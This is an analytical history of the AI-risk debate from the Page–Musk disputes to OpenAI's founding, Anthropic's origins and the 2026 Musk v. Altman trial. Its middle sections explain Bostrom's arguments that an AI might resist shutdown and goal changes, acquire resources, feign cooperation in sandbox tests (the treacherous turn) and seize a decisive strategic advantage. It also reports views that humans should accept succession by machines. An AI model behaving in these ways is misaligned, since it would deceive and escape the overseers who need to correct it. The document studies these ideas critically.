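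The defender would then point out that no species lasts forever and that parents are usually glad when their children surpass them. Page also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and would have to be digital to do so. On that view, insisting on keeping humans in charge may leave most of the universe empty. The view also holds that trying to stop or enslave digital minds would wrong them, and that letting them be free would almost certainly turn out well. Tegmark reports that Page's main fears were that paranoia would delay this future and that the military would take over AI. Google's agreement to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands is consistent with the second fear.

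Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), defended a position similar to Page's at a conference that Tegmark organised in January 2015. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The writer David A. Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

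Calling Musk a speciesist doesn't answer his main objection. Someone who gives every mind equal weight still has to count the death of every human being as an enormous loss, so equal concern for machines is no reason to let them kill people. At most, it would be a reason to accept a future in which people gradually have fewer children and machines make up more of the population.

The argument also depends on the machines being conscious. Yet when Tegmark and Page discussed over dinner whether machines would have to be conscious, Page called the question a red herring. If he was right, his defender needs another reason to think a universe full of machines would be worth having. A defender could reply that nobody can prove other people are conscious either, and that we judge them by what they do, but this is a poor basis for an irreversible decision because, if the judgement is wrong, nobody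 will be left to enjoy the result.

Page's confidence that free digital minds would behave well is the weakest part of his position. The accounts describe Musk asking why they would, but include no convincing answer. The competition that Metz and colleagues describe makes the problem worse, because whoever is best at getting resources would win, whether or not their values are good.

The two men may have disagreed less than it seems about what AI could eventually do. Much of their quarrel was about whether it would be a catastrophe for machines to replace humans, a question no experiment could have settled.

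### The safety meeting at SpaceX

The board that DeepMind's founders had demanded first met on 14 August 2015, about nineteen months after Google announced the purchase. Musk hosted the meeting at SpaceX, less than four weeks after the party. Page attended, along with Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. It's hard to see how the board could oversee Google independently with Page and Schmidt, the company's two most senior people, taking part.

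Isaacson, who calls the board a "safety council", says that this was also its last meeting and that Musk thought the board was worthless. He says this led Musk to start holding his own dinners on AI safety and to seek out Obama. But Isaacson dates the Obama meeting to May 2015, three months before the date Metz and colleagues give for the board. Either one of the dates is wrong or disappointment with the board was not the reason Musk sought out Obama.

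Hassabis left with a different grievance. He had hoped that the best researchers would work towards AGI in a single careful team, without competitors to hurry them. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting, and both went on to back OpenAI, a competitor that started that December. *Book review* on LessWrong quotes Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, which describes him as angry that his guests had come in good faith and then used what they heard to "double-cross him". Mallaby spoke to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the passage is good evidence of how Hassabis felt, but weaker evidence of what Musk and Hoffman intended.

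Musk would say that he started a competitor because the board gave him no power over Google, while Hassabis would say that having a competitor made AGI more dangerous. Both had a point, since a board that could neither stop a project nor publish its concerns would have offered little protection, and a second laboratory gave each side a reason to hurry. Legg's 2009 plan was for the leading team to shift its effort to safety once it was making good progress, which became harder to do as soon as another team could overtake it.

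### Obama and the governors

Musk tried to persuade politicians as well as competitors. By his account, he met Obama alone in May 2015, explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," he told Isaacson, but he realised the president wasn't going to do anything about it. In court in 2026 he said he had "really just wanted to warn him about AI". Savitt, a lawyer in the case, asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. The question doesn't disprove Musk's account, but he is the only source for what they discussed.

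Musk testified that he raised AI risk with "anyone and everyone" and that his brother told him it was "a buzzkill". He argued about it over dinner with Zuckerberg and LeCun, who weren't persuaded. In July 2017 he warned a meeting of US state governors about AI and asked them to regulate it before a disaster rather than after one.

Congress passed no law to restrain advanced AI in the years that followed. Musk was asking politicians to restrict a promising industry because of machines that didn't exist, and he could point to no accident. When he met Obama, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had not yet beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and most researchers thought such a win was about ten years away. Four people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that by late 2017, a few months after he spoke to the governors, Musk was planning to take control of OpenAI and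 combine it with Tesla.

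## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and its readers, 2014 and 2015

Before 2014, most people who took AI risk seriously had learned about it from online essays or from someone like Hassabis. Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave them a book they could recommend. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, and within eight months both Musk and Altman had publicly praised it.

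Bostrom's conclusion is more careful than the book's reputation suggests. Gregor Betz mapped the argument premise by premise in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). In Betz's reconstruction, Bostrom concludes that an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and that an existential catastrophe is a plausible outcome of one if nobody does enough to prevent it.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* rests mainly on four claims, and one of his examples can illustrate all four. In an extract from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy.

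### Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals

The first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) defined it this way in *The Superintelligent Will*. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), found little difference between the paper's arguments for the thesis and the book's.

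Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The sponsor's AI could therefore understand exactly what its developers meant by "happy" and still pursue something else that satisfies the goal they gave it.

Bostrom argues that such an intelligent mind might not discover what is morally right and act on it. Even if there are moral facts, and they motivate everyone who fully grasps them, he says, an AI could be superb at planning without the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his life around it.

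This is a good reply, but it only concerns which minds are possible, and many readers assume it establishes more. Developers don't pick goals at random, so a possible goal may still be an unlikely one. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version of the thesis, using as one example AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which Legg had used in his dissertation. AIXI can have essentially any goal, but nobody could ever build it. To argue that goals unlike ours are likely as well as possible, Bostrom adds that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That was plausible for goals that programmers write by hand, but it is less obvious for systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing.

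### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

An AI with a strange goal might still be harmless if it kept to itself. Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
- becoming more intelligent
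- developing better technology
- acquiring resources.

The sponsor's AI can't make the sponsor happy once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to resist its developers replacing its goal, because its future self would then do less for the sponsor's happiness. More money and computing power would help it as well. It can reach these conclusions without fearing death or being greedy.

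Developers could try giving the AI a small goal that it can finish. Bostrom answers with an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the batch, and each round of checks halves the remaining chance of an error. After $n$ rounds, the probability that the AI has met its goal is

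$$1-0.01\times 2^{-n}.$$

The probability that the AI has achieved its goal rises with every check but never reaches 1. An AI whose only goal is to maximise that probability therefore always has a reason to run another check and to acquire the resources for it.

The reply depends on those conditions. If checking has a downside for the AI, it will eventually stop. An AI designed to be satisfied with 99.9% will also stop, after four rounds in this example. Bostrom has shown that a small goal doesn't make a maximiser safe, but this doesn't settle whether developers will build maximisers.

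Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, later identified a gap at the same point. The argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Almost any action might raise the sponsor's happiness by a tiny amount, and it isn't clear that the AI would always have a strong enough reason to take such an action for us to predict that it will.

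Bostrom wrote that strategic considerations might significantly qualify his examples of AIs seeking resources. For instance, an AI with powerful rivals may find that others have already taken what it wants. His most alarming predictions, such as an AI spreading across the universe to collect matter and energy, are about a system that faces no serious opposition.

### Why passing a test may prove little

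Any sensible developer would test the sponsor's AI before giving it much power, but Bostrom's third claim is that good behaviour in those tests might be weak evidence that the AI is safe. In the scenario he called the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it becomes smarter. When it is strong enough, it begins without warning to pursue its goal directly.

At first the AI pleases its sponsor by answering questions, being good company and making money. Each improvement makes it better at this. Eventually it is intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more fully and reliably. If people could still stop it, it hides the idea and keeps behaving as before until they can't. The AI has the same goal throughout and starts plotting only when it finds a better way to achieve it.

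The natural objection is that careful tests in a sealed environment, or sandbox, would expose the problem. Bostrom's answer is that behaving well in the sandbox is useful to every AI that wants to get out, whatever it plans to do afterwards. Let $p$ be the developers' initial probability that the AI has a dangerous goal, and let $q$ be the chance that a dangerous AI passes the test. If safe AIs always pass, the probability of danger after a pass is

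$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 50%, passing a test that catches half of all dangerous AIs lowers the probability to a third. If a dangerous AI is clever enough to pass every time, $q$ is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

Bostrom also thought that past experience would make AI developers overconfident. In his story, driverless vehicles have fewer accidents as their software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. That holds until an AI is smart enough to have a reason to hide something. He even suggested that an AI might let its developers shut it down after an interesting malfunction. They would think they had understood the fault, and would put more trust in a successor with much the same goal.

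This reply makes the claim very hard to test. If good behaviour never counts as evidence, no amount of it could show that any system is safe, and people would have to suspect the machines they already own. This objection is weaker if developers can look inside a system as well as watch what it does. There may also be a stage at which an AI can think of deceiving people but cannot yet do it well. If that stage lasts long enough, its developers would catch some clumsy attempts.

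### How one project could take control

The fourth claim is about speed. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarised what Bostrom meant by a "decisive strategic advantage": a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. In the historical cases he looked at, leading projects were between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. Whether that is enough depends on how fast AI improves. If two projects improve at the same rate, doubling their capability in every period of length $T$, and one is ahead by a time $L$, the leader is more capable by a factor of

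$$2^{L/T}.$$

A three-month lead makes the leading AI about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, but more than 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. If an AI turned on its sponsor in the slow case, the police, the sponsor's competitors and other AIs could probably deal with it. In the fast case, they might pose no threat to it.

In Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread. He argued that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the method makes up for the difference in size, and that it usually earns more by selling the method than by hiding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely. One member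 replied that an AI could steal what it couldn't produce, and Christiano answered that others were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets by force.

Bostrom argued for treating AI as an exception because it may bring an abrupt rise in productivity. Christiano agreed that a very fast change could give one project a decisive lead, especially if it surprised everyone else. He and Bostrom mainly disagreed about how likely such a change was. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grace quotes, was more doubtful. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures (overall system designs) make a huge difference. Grace added that AI could outperform all of humanity without any single AI being in charge, if its copies worked for different owners.

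This is the weakest of the four claims, and the other three depend on it, because slow progress would give people time to catch a failed deception and would leave the AI with rivals. The same dispute arose again over a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies to a reviewer who argued that if progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance to get AI right.

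### Musk, Hawking and Russell

On 3 August 2014, Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet that day, he hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was increasingly probable. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.) Adam Pasick (2014) reprinted both tweets in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. Musk had read the book before it went on sale in the United States, according to Alyssa Newcomb (2014) in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*.

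Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can't have been what first alarmed Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and tried to stop its sale before the book came out. In January 2014 he told the Huffington Post that he hoped "the AI is nice to us", according to the blog post *Summoning The Demon* (2014). Scripps News' *Elon Musk on AI* says he discussed his AI investments on CNBC that June, and describes him as fairly consistent on the subject.

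Musk gave his best-known warning on 24 October 2014 at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. He compared its developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure that he can control the demon. Silicon Republic reported that he was also increasingly inclined to favour regulation. According to the transcript in Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he said all this in answer to an audience member who had asked whether he planned to enter the field. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015.

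The demon story resembles Bostrom's tale of the researchers and their sandbox because people in both are too confident in their precautions. But Musk didn't mention the treacherous turn, and Hassabis had already warned him about machines that escape control. It is hard to find anything in Musk's remarks at MIT that he could only have learned from the book.

Stephen Hawking's warnings also began before the book came out. In the spring of 2014 he, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in a newspaper essay that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. But they named Bostrom's institute among the few places studying the problem, so they already knew of his work. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject, quotes this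 remark alongside others by Gates and Russell.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had come to the subject through his own field. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, and their 2010 edition already listed the end of the human race among the possible consequences of success in AI. Bostrom cites that edition in his 2012 paper, though on the value of information to an agent. AI researchers are familiar with the core of the problem, which is that a program that optimises the wrong objective well gives bad results. Russell wanted his colleagues to make the risks of superintelligence a central concern of their work.

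### The Puerto Rico meeting

Many of these people met at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. The group photograph in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* includes Bostrom, Russell, Musk, Sutskever, Tallinn, Yudkowsky, Vinge and all three founders of DeepMind. The attendees also included Hanson and Christiano, who had both questioned Bostrom's fourth claim, and Sutton, who thought that people should not resist succession by machines.

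The organisers released an open letter afterwards calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Its most direct demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached list of research topics covered employment, law and autonomous weapons, as well as keeping control of very capable systems. The letter itself didn't mention extinction. Hawking, Musk and Hassabis signed it, and so did LeCun, who rejected the extinction argument. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone accepted Bostrom's reasoning, though it is better evidence of how far the field had moved since 2008, when Legg called the subject almost taboo.

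Musk also gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research. This was a small part of his fortune, but he could expect no financial return from it, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than the letter.

### Gates and Altman

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in a public Q&A on Reddit later that month that he was "in the camp that is concerned about superintelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, and thought their intelligence would become a concern a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk "and some others" and didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. (Andrew Ng and LeCun, two leading researchers, were among the unconcerned.) Gates used Bostrom's term, though the only person he named was Musk. By the end of March he was publicly recommending Bostrom's book, but it is unclear whether he had read it before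 the Q&A.

Altman wrote more than any of them. He ran Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and published two posts in February and early March 2015. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he claimed that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger, but less likely to kill everyone. Legg had ranked the same two risks in the same order four years earlier.

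Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic, and much of his reasoning follows Bostrom's second claim. He thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than malice, while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could use the resources that people use. He compared this to the way we wash our hands without ill will towards the bacteria. He also expected survival to be a useful subgoal for many programs, whatever their designers asked for.

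He had another reason, which he didn't get from Bostrom. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted. This is his recollection, but the claim is modest and he had little reason to invent it.

In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked every government to regulate the technology, although he usually thought governments regulated technology too much. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He wasn't optimistic that such measures would stop anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. Bostrom had a similar view of sandboxes, though Altman referred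 to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, which readers of Yudkowsky would have recognised. Altman also wanted the law to require that the first superhuman system do no harm to humanity, but admitted that nobody knew how to build one that would comply.

At the end, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts: Dario Amodei, Paul Buchheit, Matt Bush, Patrick Collison, Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Geoff Ralston. He singled out Amodei, writing "especially Dario". Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. So Altman was already discussing AI risk with people from the circle that had worried about it first. The thanks don't show what Amodei believed in 2015 or which changes he suggested.

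Altman had planned to write only about regulation. After he asked a few people to read his drafts, he decided to add a post explaining why people should be afraid. This is the drafts' only known effect, and the added post contains his most quoted sentence about AI risk.

Altman had no AI company to promote when he wrote his posts on AI, as a commenter on *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* pointed out, and he had not yet emailed Musk about starting a laboratory. But the subject was already fashionable among his peers. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* noted that he was following Musk and Gates, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) made the same point in its headline.

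### How much the book changed

The ideas in *Superintelligence* predated the book. Bostrom credited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers from 2008 on instrumental goals, and he used Yudkowsky's warnings about imagining machines as people. Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion half a century earlier. Bostrom combined these ideas into one argument, answered the obvious objections, and published the result with a university press. That mattered because the subject's best-known advocate had struggled to be taken seriously by academics.

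Among the famous readers, Altman is the most likely to have changed his mind because of the book, since he praised it and repeated part of its reasoning. But he had already set out his views on AGI and its prospects in a blog post titled "AI" in February 2014, months before the book came out. He could also have heard the same arguments from Muehlhauser or Amodei. Musk is at least as likely as Bostrom to have influenced Gates. Musk, Hawking and Russell would almost certainly have issued warnings without the book. Musk's tweet also helped to make the book famous, so some of its apparent influence on later readers was his.

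Even admirers of *Superintelligence* could leave out its central problem, which was how to control a superintelligence at all. In December 2015, after Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, the blogger Scott Alexander complained in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that both sides of the debate kept asking who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave. He thought people should celebrate if even a Dr. Evil could control the first one, because somebody would have learned how to control it. His complaint was a little unfair, since the OpenAI interview he quoted also mentioned the danger of a single AI that "goes off the rails". But the interview's remedy was to have other AIs counteract it, and on Bostrom's fourth claim they might arrive too late.

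## How shared worries produced OpenAI and Anthropic, 2015 to 2021

On 25 May 2015, less than three months after he had asked every government to regulate superhuman AI, Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

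*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this exchange and many others that became public through Musk's lawsuit. In June 2015 Altman described the plan in more detail. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people, including Musk, Gates and Altman, would decide. Musk agreed to all of it, and they announced OpenAI that December.

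### The argument for building first

Altman's email compresses an argument that many worried people have since used to justify building AGI. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever the worried people do.
2. How well it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. The worried people would build it more safely, or share it more fairly, than whoever would otherwise be first.
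4. They have a real chance of being first, or of changing how the leader behaves.
5. By joining in, they don't add more danger than they remove.

Altman stated the first premise outright, and his remark about Google takes the second and third for granted. He didn't mention the fifth.

The first premise is plausible over a century, but the decision in 2015 also depended on timing. A new laboratory that brings AGI forward by ten years leaves everyone ten fewer years for safety research, even if AGI was always going to arrive. Altman also put off another remedy. He and Musk had discussed a letter about regulation, and in June he proposed starting the laboratory first and releasing the letter afterwards. That order makes sense for someone who thinks regulation can't stop AI, but it meant he started building before finding out what governments would do.

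Whether the second premise holds depends on which danger one has in mind. If the danger is that one company will use AGI to dominate everyone else, it matters a great deal who owns it. If the danger is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a kind owner is safer than a ruthless one only if the kind owner spends longer working out how to control it. Altman was mostly addressing the first danger in June 2015, when he called a "distributed version of the future" the safest.

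The third premise is hard to check because everyone who uses the argument vouches for themselves. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic all saw themselves as the careful ones, and they can't all have been the safest choice. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, which it did not do. The argument can work without such claims if a careful lab makes the others more careful too. Anthropic has preferred this version, and told Fortune (2025) that Amodei never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI.

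The fourth premise looked the least likely in 2015 but has held up best. Musk told OpenAI's first employees that their rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin". By December 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he had left the board. In an email that month, listed in The Tech Emails Files, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0% and lamented that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

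### The race it feared

Critics of the argument mostly attack the fifth premise. Suppose the current leader would cause a catastrophe with probability $r_1$, and the worried newcomer with a lower probability $r_2$. The newcomer has a chance $s$ of getting there first, but competition makes both of them hurry, which adds $\delta$ to the risk whoever wins. Joining the race lowers the total risk only if

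$$s\,(r_1-r_2)>\delta.$$

If, to use made-up numbers, the risk is 20% with the leader ahead and 10% with the newcomer ahead, and the newcomer has a 30% chance of overtaking, then the newcomer's care lowers the total risk by three percentage points, from 20% to 17%. If the race adds five points, the total rises to 22%, even though the newcomer is twice as safe. So someone can be right about every other premise and still do harm by acting on the argument.

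There were signs of a race from OpenAI's first day. On 11 December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined, and proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people or get "whipped". He also wanted the team to work urgently and produce a significant result within six to nine months. The founders had justified creating OpenAI by the danger they saw in DeepMind, and they were now setting its pace by DeepMind's. This doesn't prove that anyone cut corners on safety in 2016, when no system was dangerous enough for it to matter much.

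A defender can reply that the alternative was probably AGI from Google alone, where DeepMind's oversight board met once, or from a company that had never thought about the risk. If OpenAI and its successors also made safety research a normal part of the industry, $\delta$ could be smaller than critics assume, but there is no way to test what would have happened without OpenAI.

Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the tweet, noted that people on Reddit were generally confused about how to take it. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, repeats Altman's claim without raising that doubt.

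Altman wrote this more than seven years after the decision, to tease a critic who dreaded this result, so "critical" may be an exaggeration. His emails to Musk in May and June 2015 don't mention Yudkowsky. But the friendlier part of the remark fits older evidence, including Altman's 2015 posts and Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel. Yudkowsky helped persuade some capable people that AGI was possible and enormously important, and several of them then decided to build it.

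### Sutskever on openness

Three weeks after the launch, someone wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI wouldn't by itself solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to Scott Alexander's essay on OpenAI. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within the hour, on 2 January 2016.

Sutskever took the objection seriously. He reasoned that if AI improved very suddenly, which he called a "hard takeoff", and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that published everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short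 term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI's critics often cite this email as proof that the founders misled the public about openness. The criticism is partly fair, since they were recruiting people with a policy they expected to abandon. But they didn't completely hide that expectation. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* that said giving away research might not be the best approach in the longer term, for example if a technology was potentially dangerous.

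Sutskever's reasoning followed from his two assumptions, but it weakened OpenAI's original remedy. If the laboratory stops sharing its work as it nears AGI, a few people will control the technology at the most important moment, and the outcome will depend on who they are and who can overrule them. Twenty months later, the founders were fighting over both questions.

### How computing power shortened Sutskever's timeline

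The fight started because the founders needed money, which they needed because Sutskever had changed his mind about how AI advances. In February 2016 he had told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Large computer clusters were well worth having, he wrote, but they "play a less important role" than the people who produce ideas.

In July 2017 he sent Musk and Brockman a memo with a different emphasis. He wrote that neural networks, the simplest old idea, had been "right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. He still listed several missing ideas, but expected researchers to find them if they could complete large enough experiments in seven to ten days. He had seen OpenAI's program for the video game Dota improve with more computing power, and Facebook had trained an image model almost 256 times as fast on 256 chips as on one.

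Sutskever expected AI hardware to get ten times faster every year for four or five years, a total speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years, so his optimistic date for AGI was between 2023 and 2025. He thought the hardware could cost less than $10 billion.

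Private emails only seventeen months apart rarely show a leader's view changing. But Sutskever was also requesting money in the memo, so he had reason to make AGI look close and affordable. Some of his shorter-term forecasts were far too confident. He expected researchers to solve robotics completely within three years, and OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a neural network) by the end of that August.

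### The 2017 dispute over control

A non-profit was unlikely to raise billions of dollars, and by July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that it might no longer be the right structure for OpenAI. When Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans, Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018 and later a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

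They then had to decide who would run the new company. Musk wanted more than half of the equity and, in his words, would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. Under his plan of 13 September, the board would grow to about sixteen people, and he would appoint four of them. However, new directors needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so once Musk had filled his seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked the expansion that was supposed to dilute his power.

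On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, and that it was therefore a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that he had shown during the negotiation that absolute control mattered greatly to him. They asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they hadn't objected sooner because of the prospect of making money within two or three years.

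This email is better evidence than most because its admission embarrassed the people who wrote it. It also suggests that the fear of one person controlling AGI could extend to anyone. The reasoning that had justified a competitor to Google now applied to Musk and, more mildly, to Altman.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. In January 2018 Musk said OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google, and backed a suggestion to attach it to Tesla from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who was then at Tesla. Brockman replied that day that he wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people to 900 by the end of 2020 and build a massive data centre. But he also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and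 that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world to win a close race.

Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company inside the non-profit with a cap on investors' returns, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against him. Some employees disliked the idea. Joshua Achiam, a researcher there, recalled in a thread (Achiam (2023)) that he was a strong "No" on commercialisation in 2019 because he feared what the incentives would do to the company and its safety standards. By 2023 he thought Altman had done far better on safety than the likely alternatives, but he still worked for OpenAI and disclosed that he had money at stake.

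### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity for profit, reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Both sides claimed the same motive. Altman testified that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that AGI shouldn't be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). He said the founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman recalled Musk answering that maybe he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

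Altman also said that Musk refused to sign a contract making his control temporary. Notes from 2017 by Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, give this claim some support. They record that Brockman and Sutskever wanted an "ironclad" guarantee to spread power after two or three years, and that Musk responded that the whole list was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company. No such record supports the remark about his children. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, and former board members testified that they had removed him in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour that included a lack of candour.

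Musk testified that he had wanted "the opposite of Google", which he described as an open-source non-profit, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He traced the idea to his quarrel with Page. But in a November 2015 email he suggested an ordinary corporation with a non-profit alongside it, and in a January 2016 email he approved Sutskever's plan to become less open. Still, he drafted the launch announcement's line about having no obligation to make money, and gave about $38 million, for which he received no equity. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), he accepted at trial that he had once supported a for-profit arm and said he objected to letting it overshadow the charity. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk's AGI plans on safety grounds.

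Sutskever said he had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, and that his stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His willingness to give up a certain fortune in 2015 for a non-profit with poor odds of success is good evidence that he believed in the project at the time. By 2026, however, his stake gave him an obvious interest in defending OpenAI's change of structure.

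On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk said he would appeal. ABC News reported that the judge had told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so neither man can cite the verdict as proof that he was the one who cared about those risks.

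### How Dario Amodei came to worry

Amodei worked at OpenAI during the founders' quarrel over control but was not part of it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he began as a biologist, hoping to treat diseases that had affected him and his family. He says he moved into AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He "quickly came to understand" that AI would also bring serious risks, and was working on them by 2016.

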